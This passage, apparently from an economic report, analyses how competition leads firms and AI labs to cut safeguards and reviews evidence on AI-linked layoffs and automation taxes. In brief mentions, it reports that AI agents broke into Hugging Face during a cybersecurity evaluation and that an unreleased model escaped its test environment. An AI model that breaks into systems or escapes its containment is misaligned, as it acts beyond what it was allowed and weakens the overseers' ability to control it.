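Funds sold together before modern AI. Meng and Chen cite research on August 2007, when quantitative funds cut similar positions at the same time and suffered extreme losses. They also cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when a large sell order set off automated trading that erased about $1 trillion of market value within minutes. The Flash Crash is weaker evidence for their argument because the automated execution of orders played a large part in it. Their model is about funds that make the same predictions, which they explicitly distinguish from automated execution.

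## Cutting safeguards under competition

An AI developer that spends three months testing a new model may lose its customers to a rival in that time. Testing is one kind of *safeguard*, along with human review, security and other measures that make AI failures less likely or less harmful. Models of races describe the developer's problem fairly well, but they are a poor fit for an insurer that only uses the model, because it is unlikely to lose its market if a competitor automates claims a few months earlier. The insurer has to decide whether to pay people to check the AI's work, and how far to trust the systems of the firms it deals with.

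### A race in which care costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its capability *c* is random and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

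A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The number *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. But if one team lowers its safety level to about 0.82 while its rival stays fully careful, its chance of winning rises to about two thirds and its average payoff to about 0.54 (0.82 × 2/3). The rival's best reply is 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, and the levels keep falling toward 0.5, where neither team gains by changing its safety level. At that point the chance of a disaster is 50 percent, and each team gets 0.25 on average, half of what it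 would get if both took full precautions.

The race therefore works much like a prisoner's dilemma. Both teams would prefer joint restraint, but neither would show full restraint even if it were certain the other would. Unlike in the textbook case, each team's best safety level depends on its rival's, so a team that trusted its rival to show restraint would be more careful itself.

With *n* teams, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

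*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Going from two teams to five in the example raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent, because each team has a smaller chance of winning to put at risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
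|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the size of the lead matters most. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 here, since at any higher level the runner-up could profitably undercut it. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and *e*. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 10, the risk in that case is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

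How well the model fits companies depends mostly on *e*, which measures how bad losing the race is relative to a disaster. Five teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions at μ = 1 if *e* is 0.2 or less. A low *e* seems right if a disaster would ruin the developer along with everyone else, since losing a market to a competitor should be far less bad. If the disaster is an embarrassing product recall, losing the race may well be worse, which would put *e* above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave aside. Taken literally, the model implies that developers have more reason to risk small failures than catastrophes.

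A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless has a reason to hurry even if it bears them no ill will. At *e* = 0.2, losing to a fully careful rival is worth 0.8 to a team, but losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.5 is worth only 0.4. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, used an argument of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that holding back entirely would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

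### When a partner's weakness becomes your own

Firms can also neglect safeguards when they aren't racing each other. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with the example of airlines, which could screen the bags they checked in themselves but normally couldn't screen bags transferred from other airlines. Two companies whose AI systems have access to each other's data are in a similar position.

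In this example, protection costs a firm $185,000. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a failure that costs it $1 million. An unprotected partner adds a 0.1 chance of the same loss, even if the firm itself is protected. A second failure does no further damage. The table gives each firm's expected cost in thousands of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
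| **A protects itself** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **A does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If B protects itself, A does too, because spending 185 avoids an expected loss of 200. If B does not, protection reduces A's expected loss by only 180, because in a tenth of the cases where it would prevent a failure at A, a failure at B causes the loss anyway. A then stays unprotected, and both firms expect to lose 280 each instead of spending 185 each on protection. This is an assurance game in which the worse outcome is fairly easy to avoid. A protects itself if it thinks B is at least 25 percent likely to do so.

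The game between the two firms depends on the price of protection. Below 180, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. From 180 to 200, they are in the assurance game, where each protects itself if it expects the other to. From 200 to 280, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither protects itself even if the other does, though both would be better off if both did. Above 280, protection costs the firms more than their combined benefit from it. A modest rise in the price could therefore lead firms that would have protected themselves if they trusted each other to go without protection even when they do.

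More firms make the assurance game much harder. A bomb in a suitcase can destroy only one plane, but a computer virus can spread to every machine on a network. If ten connected firms each pose a separate 0.1 risk to all the others while unprotected, protection is worth 200 × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> to a firm, where *k* is the number of other firms without it. One careless firm is enough to make protection at 185 a bad buy for the other nine. If none of the ten protects itself, each expects to lose about 690. A firm would then protect itself alone only if that cost less than about 77. (In a follow-up on firms that differ from one another, Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, gave conditions under which a change by some firms tips the rest.)

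The trap depends on a firm's safeguards being useless against harm from outside. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with vaccination, which does protect people from infection by others and is therefore worth more when fewer others are vaccinated. Safeguards against some AI failures work more like vaccination. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one of two reasons for stronger safeguards. A platform can defend itself against such intruders, and its defences are worth more when developers are careless. The assurance game better describes firms that have already given a partner's system access, for example by giving its agents a login.

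### Reviewing an AI that is nearly always right

Firms that use AI often rely on people to catch its errors, and this safeguard can get more expensive as the AI improves. For example, suppose an insurer's staff check claims decisions drafted by AI. A careful check catches any error but costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort. The insurer can see whether the final decision was right but not how carefully the reviewer checked it, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision.

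If the AI errs in one decision out of ten, a check raises the chance of the bonus from 90 to 100 percent. The bonus has to be $10 to make that worth $1 of effort. With an AI that errs once in a hundred decisions, it has to be $100, and the insurer pays it for all the decisions the AI got right by itself too. If an error costs $500, the sums per decision are:

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed | Saving from review |
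|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $50 |
| 1% | $100 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.50 |

In the second row, review would save $5 for $1 of effort, but the insurer gives it up because getting that review would require paying $100. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by adopting AI later, dropping review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

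*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. With a fixed bonus per correct answer, this cost grows in proportion to one over the error rate, as in the table. More complicated schemes of this kind might slow the growth but cannot stop it.

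The proposed remedy is to plant errors. If the insurer secretly adds errors to 5 percent of the AI's drafts and pays reviewers $20 for each planted error they correct, a careful check earns a reviewer $1 on average, however rarely the AI makes mistakes on its own. Review then costs $1 per decision instead of $100, which suggests that the paradox is partly a result of bad contracts. The remedy works only if reviewers can't tell the altered drafts from the others. The theory also assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort, whereas some people take pride in their work or fear for their jobs.

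Planted errors may also help with a second difficulty, which is that reviewers stay skilled by dealing with failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula, based on the work of Singh and colleagues, for the share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant:

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people have to work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and on 91 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. Checking correct output might teach them something too, but the share still rises as failures get rarer unless that teaches as much as finding an error does.

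A monopolist would have the same problem. Competition matters when customers cannot see which insurers review their AI's decisions. Suppose an error costs $500, of which the insurer bears $50 and the policyholder $450. If the AI errs once in a hundred decisions and review costs $1 per decision, review saves the insurer 50 cents and the policyholder $4.50. Policyholders would pay a dollar more for reviewed decisions if they could recognize them. If they can't, an insurer loses money on review whatever its competitors do. Whether insurers are in a prisoner's dilemma then depends on whether they all end up worse off from dropping review, for example because the public stops trusting any of them. If they don't, only the policyholders lose, and the insurers have no reason to want an agreement to keep review.

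### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which governs how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it then requires, takes competitors' conduct into account. When OpenAI introduced this version, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

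A sound argument supports such a clause. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's system, refusing them the same help prevents less harm, just as protection saves a firm 180 instead of 200 when its partner is unprotected. But several developers can reason this way at once. Each may find that its own adjustment adds little to the total risk, even though the adjustments together add a lot. The fourth condition requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's level of protection but doesn't specify by how much.

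A conditional policy can also deter rivals from relaxing safeguards first, because a developer that expects others to match any relaxation has less to gain from it. Tit for tat sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Deterrence works only if rivals notice the clause and believe it, and if the gain from moving first is small compared with the later loss. A developer that expects one lucrative launch to settle the market would not be deterred.

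OpenAI still used the framework in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already revising the framework by then, and puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That figure gives some idea of what a rival could save by operating without such monitoring.

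People inside the industry describe similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Such statements don't show whether the developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both they would prefer joint restraint to a race.

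According to the same summary, OpenAI also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress to help establish a common yardstick. In the race model, teams that can see each other's capabilities usually take more risks than teams with no information about capabilities. But that model doesn't include agreements, and developers could hardly keep to a shared limit without a way to tell who has reached it.

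### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for others to do so. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

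Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The two assessments can both be right, because a company might sell its next model six weeks late, at considerable cost, and hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

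Under a second measure, which may matter more, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

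The delay shows that a leading developer can hold back a little without an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one could hold back for a year. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. However, one morning's price is weak evidence, and the essay also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, but this followed an accident in which an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

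### When care pays for itself

The race argument leaves out much of what a careless firm could lose. Suppose two developers can each skip their final tests. If only one skips them, it launches first and takes $30 million of profit from the other. If both skip them, they launch together and neither gains. Skipping the tests raises a firm's chance of an accident by 10 percentage points.

If an accident costs the firm $200 million in lost customers and compensation, skipping testing costs it $20 million on average. Each firm is then $10 million better off skipping, whatever the other does, but when both skip, each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had tested. If an accident costs the firm $400 million, skipping costs $40 million on average, which is more than the $30 million at stake in the launch, so both firms test without needing trust or an agreement. Firms switch from skipping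 to testing when an accident would cost them more than $300 million, counting only the costs they bear themselves.

Customers and courts can therefore end this dilemma by making carelessness expensive enough. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a firm that had to pay for its partner's losses would pay up to 300 for protection, instead of 200. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that airlines with good security could publicly refuse passengers and bags from airlines without it. A bank could similarly refuse to connect its systems to a careless supplier's.

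Firms can still gain by skipping safety tests when customers blame the whole industry for an accident. Suppose an accident at either developer costs each developer $200 million. If both skip their tests, each expects to lose $38 million from accidents, compared with $20 million if customers blamed only the developer responsible. But a firm deciding alone still gains $10 million by skipping if the other tests, and $12 million if the other also skips. Shared blame does give each firm a strong interest in the other's care. It could make giving safety methods away profitable, if that spared a rival an accident, and it makes an agreement to test more valuable to both.

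Amodei argues that concern for reputation already leads developers to adopt more responsible practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, but he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Amodei has a stake in this claim and gives no figures to support it. The effect is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety, and it would weaken if either changed. Companies also gain reputation only from practices that outsiders can see.

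Reputation and liability prevent ordinary failures better than catastrophes, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion is considering a launch that would add ten percentage points to the risk of an accident causing $100 billion of harm. The added risk would cost the public $10 billion on average but the owners at most $500 million, so they would still expect to gain from a launch worth $1 billion to them.

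Most firms that only use AI are well below this ceiling and have less reason to hurry. A bank that waits a year can buy a model whose faults other banks have already found. If its chatbot misleads customers, they complain to the bank. Its safeguards are weakest where the harm falls on people whose business it doesn't need, such as job applicants whom a shared screening tool rejects.

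## What firms have done so far, and with what effects

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that he predicted most companies would "reach the same conclusion" within a year.

Taken at face value, Dorsey's explanation fits a dominant strategy. If AI can do the work for less, Block saves money by cutting the jobs even if every competitor keeps its staff. Block also shows how little of the harm in the layoff model falls on the firm that causes it. It earns fees when people buy things, so a national fall in spending would hurt it, but its own former employees are far too few to affect its sales. However, a company that had hired too many people might give the same explanation, since it sounds better to investors.

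### Whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do

Competitors that adopt AI at about the same time are not necessarily copying each other. If five insurers automate their claims departments in the same spring, the last four may be reacting to the first, or all five may be reacting to a better model released over the winter. To tell which, a researcher needs an event that makes AI cheaper for only one insurer, such as a discount negotiated by its parent company, and then has to see whether the other four respond.

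| If one insurer automates more, the others | Their choices are | As in |
|---|---|---|
| automate more too | strategic complements | the reverse big push |
| carry on as planned | independent | the layoff model |
| automate less | strategic substitutes | the shared hiring algorithm |

A study that found no imitation among firms would be evidence only against a reverse big push, not against the layoff model, though people often look for imitation as proof of an AI arms race.

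Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that firms under scrutiny over labor issues invest specifically in AI automation and not in other information technology. This suggests that trouble with its own workforce gives a firm a reason to automate even if no competitor does. Competition may add to this pressure, since a firm with many competitors is less able to withstand a labor dispute.

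Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, analyzed a survey of some 7,000 French firms conducted between February and April 2026. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67 percent used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains. Many firms adopted the technology before seeing such gains, perhaps because they feared falling behind or because they were trying out something cheap and promising. On the other hand, 38 percent named a lack of uses for AI as the main obstacle to using more of it, which a firm would probably not say if it felt its survival depended on matching its rivals' AI. Neither result separates rivalry from other motives.

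Firms that reverse AI layoffs illustrate a different problem, which is poor forecasting. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new AI voice bot, and admitted that it still needed the jobs. By contrast, a firm caught in a prisoner's dilemma or a reverse big push would gain nothing by rehiring alone.

### What a stated reason for a layoff is worth

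The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The table takes its totals from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) and its AI figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026).

| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
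|---|---|---|
| Employer cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |

Announced job cuts linked to AI rose by 160 percent, while total announced job cuts fell by 41 percent. We can infer little about AI from the fall in the total, because more than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92 percent from an exceptionally high level in 2025.

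A few large announcements can move these numbers a great deal. AI-linked cuts jumped from 1,265 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November, but much of the jump may come from one company's plan for the next four years rather than from firms imitating each other. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 of November's cuts, and 15,790 of the cuts were in Ohio, the home state of Procter & Gamble. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI as one of several reasons. Insurers also announced 5,711 cuts, slightly more than in their previous record month, November 2008. One of them, Allstate, named AI as a factor.

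An employer's stated reason for job cuts is weak evidence of their cause because the employer chooses it and nobody checks it. A company with falling sales may cite AI to look modern, while one that fears a backlash may cite restructuring. When a company has several reasons, its announcement doesn't show how many jobs it would have cut without AI. Some announced cuts never happen. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, who said that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

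The count can also be too low, because a firm that stops hiring graduates when AI does their work announces nothing and lays off no one. Even so, the known cuts are small compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4 percent.

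### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records show how many people firms employ, regardless of the reasons firms give. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compared employment across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

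Across all ages, employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The often-quoted gap of 19 percent comes from comparing these two changes (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

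The gap can reach 19 percent without 19 percent of these jobs disappearing, because it also widens when young people move to less exposed occupations. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second, the numbers become 90 and 110. The gap is then 18 percent, although everyone still has a job. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2 percent below its November 2022 level. The true loss is probably larger, since employment grew in every older age group. If the collective harm comes from lost wages, total employment matters more than the gap.

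Employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. Base pay has hardly changed so far, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. This roughly matches the fixed-wage case of the layoff model.

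A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in official records of hires and departures. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that this gap is smaller for older workers.

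Departures fell almost as much, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose a firm with 100 young employees normally loses ten a year and hires ten. If hiring falls by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, it hires 7.2 and loses 7.7. Applicants have over a quarter fewer openings, but the firm shrinks by only half a person a year. This helps explain why Banque de France's *Generative AI* found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The fall in departures also makes the cause of the hiring decline uncertain, because fewer people leave their jobs in a weak economy, so firms have fewer posts to fill.

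Canadian evidence is more mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. *AI on the Horizon*, by the research group Signal49, reports that businesses have hired less since chatbots reached consumers, also regardless of exposure. However, a Bank of Canada analysis found that the risk of unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since 2019. The main reason, as in the American and French data, was that unemployed workers in those occupations had more trouble finding a job. But this comparison includes the pandemic and three years when ChatGPT did not exist.

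### How much of this AI caused

All these studies measure exposure, a judgment about what AI could do in an occupation. They mostly don't observe which firms use AI. A translator's job counts as highly exposed even if the employer has never bought an AI tool. Anything else that hurts translators more than plumbers will also look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. In favor of an AI effect, they note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and that it remains when they exclude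 technology firms. It is also not obvious why higher interest rates would hurt beginners most in the jobs that people use AI to automate.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the earlier American results and judged AI an implausible explanation. Another critic, the sociologist Antonio Casilli, suggests in *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI* that firms have turned young employees into freelancers, who are paid by invoice and so don't appear in payroll data. This could partly explain the results for programmers and translators, but it would also have to explain why the change affected beginners so much more than their experienced colleagues.

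In Sweden, where registers cover the whole workforce, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. Because the comparison is within each employer, a bad year for the whole company cannot explain the difference. According to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, the same research attributes most of the overall fall in job advertisements to the weaker economy.

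Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) came closer to observing adoption directly. They used résumé data on 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment then fell sharply at adopting firms relative to other firms because adopters slowed junior hiring, while senior employment hardly changed. The method misses firms that only buy AI subscriptions for their staff. Firms that advertise such posts may also differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring, for example if they were already reorganizing.

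Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced job openings for beginners in exposed occupations. They do not establish by how much, and the effect on total employment is too small or too recent to detect. The French treasury, DG Trésor, likewise concluded that research cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

### Why adopters can look successful while the industry loses

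To find out whether AI benefits firms, researchers often compare firms that adopt it with firms that don't. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) did this with French data from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT. After firms adopted AI, their employment and sales rose relative to those of other firms. The change in employment depended on how firms used AI, with growth where they used it for computer security and declines where they used it for administrative work.

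Such a comparison cannot reveal the harm in the layoff model. Take the ten firms from the earlier example, each with ten workers. Automating a job saves $20 a day and reduces spending on the firms' products by $35, which all ten firms share equally. Now suppose five firms automate all their jobs:

| | Savings per day | Lost sales per day | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five that automate | $200 | $175 | +$25 |
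| Each of the five that don't | $0 | $175 | −$175 |

A study of these ten firms would find that automating raises profit by $200 a day. That correctly estimates the adopters' advantage over the other firms, but the ten firms together have lost $750 a day. The comparison doesn't capture the $175 in lost sales because adopters and non-adopters lose the same amount. If the other five firms also automate, every firm will make $150 a day less than it did before any of them automated.

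The same thing can happen in studies of jobs. If AI layoffs made people spend less in restaurants, restaurants would hire fewer young people too. Employment in less exposed occupations would fall, and the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure would shrink even as the damage grew. Researchers have to compare heavily automated industries or regions with similar, less automated ones to detect a shared loss, and even then they will miss any loss that spreads evenly across the country.

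### Profits, prices and spending

The layoff model predicts that firms' profits will fall while mass layoffs spread. American data currently show neither. Labor's share of national income is at a historic low, according to *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an In These Times opinion piece highly critical of the AI industry. Since the economy is still growing, owners' income must be growing too, whereas in a fully developed trap owners would be losing along with workers.

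National figures are a poor test of the model, however, because they include the profits of companies that sell chips, computing and AI, while the model is about firms that replace their staff with AI. AI investment is also currently adding to sales across the economy. In These Times cites a projection that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle will spend more than $800 billion on capital investment in 2026, and estimates that AI has driven about half of recent economic growth.

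In the earlier example with 100 jobs, outside buyers spent $7,000 a day, and the firms' combined profit was $2,000 without automation. Suppose an investment boom raises outside spending to $10,500 while the firms replace all their workers. Their profit doubles to $4,000, but with the same boom and no automation they would have earned $5,500. Rising profits are therefore compatible with the layoff model. The relevant comparison is with what the firms would have earned if they had all held back from automating, which no company's accounts record.

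Prices do not suggest a shortage of customers either. Consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, up from 3.6 percent in the year to September, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In the layoff model, prices fall as automation spreads. Rising prices better fit the investment boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model, though inflation has many other possible causes.

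Genre and Parpais report that, over the next three years, the French firms in the Banque de France survey expect larger productivity gains, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. This means they expect to keep most of what they save. They may be right, for instance if they face little competition, and then they will be glad they adopted AI. But each firm may also be assuming that its rivals' prices will stay the same while its own costs fall. If the rivals save just as much and compete for the same customers, prices will fall. The survey answers are therefore also consistent with firms entering a prisoner's dilemma without expecting their rivals to cut prices.

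### Whether harm would be visible yet

Even if the layoff model were right, its effects would be tiny today. American employers linked 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If AI caused all of them, and each worker had earned $100,000 a year and replaced 30 percent of it elsewhere, the lost income would be about $10 billion a year. American consumers spend more than $20 trillion a year, so their spending would fall by at most 0.05 percent. The five technology companies' planned investment is 80 times the lost income. We would therefore expect healthy sales in 2026 whether or not the mechanism exists.

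Past mass layoffs provide a better test of the link between one firm's cuts and another's sales. In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2020), Christina Gathmann, Ines Helm and Uta Schönberg compared German regions that had suffered a mass layoff with similar regions that had not. The affected regions lost many more jobs than the original layoff had cut, so large layoffs can hurt other employers. But the further losses fell especially on firms in the same broad industry as the original one. These firms probably suffered because they shared suppliers, customers or a pool of skilled workers with it. Lost spending by the dismissed workers is a less likely main cause, because it should have hurt shops, restaurants and hairdressers most.

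AI layoffs are probably less harmful to neighbors than these cases. A plant that closes or shrinks buys fewer parts or none, whereas a firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps producing and still needs its suppliers. The German results may therefore overstate what AI layoffs would do to a region, though they could understate it if the savings leave the region as fees to an AI company.

Evidence against the mechanism would have to come from the workers and firms it describes. If people who lost their jobs to AI soon earned nearly as much as before, there would be little lost spending for anyone to share. It would also be evidence against the mechanism if an employer in a town replaced much of its staff with AI and the shops those people used kept their sales. Low national unemployment shows only that few people have lost their jobs so far.

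The hiring data are also hard to fit to the layoff model, because the model covers people who lose a salary and most of the adjustment so far has affected people who were never hired. A graduate who works in a café instead of an accounting firm has no earlier salary to lose, but spends less than an accountant would have, and local firms lose those sales without knowing it. The damage to the shared supply of skilled workers would take even longer to appear.

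## Taxes, subsidies and transfers that change firms' incentives

A government that wants firms to automate less has to reduce what a firm gains from automating one more task. If a firm pays or receives the same amount however many tasks it automates, its profit changes but its best choice does not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply this test to policies in the layoff model, and only a tax on automation itself passes it completely.

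### A tax on each automated task

Suppose seven firms pay workers a wage of 1 per task, and AI can do a task for 0.30, so the cost saving *s* is 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and a displaced worker makes up 30 percent of the lost wage, so the demand loss ℓ is 0.35. The cost of fitting AI into a firm's work rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest.

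A firm that has automated a share *a* of its tasks then gains

0.70 − 0.35/7 − *a*

from automating the next one. The middle term is the firm's own seventh of the lost sales. The gain reaches zero at *a* = 0.65, so each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at 35 percent.

With *N* firms, a firm that automates a task bears ℓ/*N* of the resulting loss ℓ, and its rivals bear the remaining ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). The automation tax equals the rivals' share, which is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 when ℓ = 0.35 and *N* = 7. The tax lowers the gain from automating the next task to 0.35 − *a*, so firms stop automating at 35 percent of tasks. For a monopolist (*N* = 1), the tax is zero.

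In the earlier example with ten firms, a saving of $20 and no integration costs, the formula gives a tax of $31.50 per job. Any tax above $16.50 would stop automation in this example and so raise no money.

With seven firms, the tax does raise money, and who gains depends on how that money is used. The table shows profits and incomes as percentages of a firm's original payroll.

| | Tasks automated | Firm's profit compared with no automation | Workers' income |
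|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 65% | +1.6 | 55 |
| Tax of 0.30, spent elsewhere | 35% | −4.4 | 76 |
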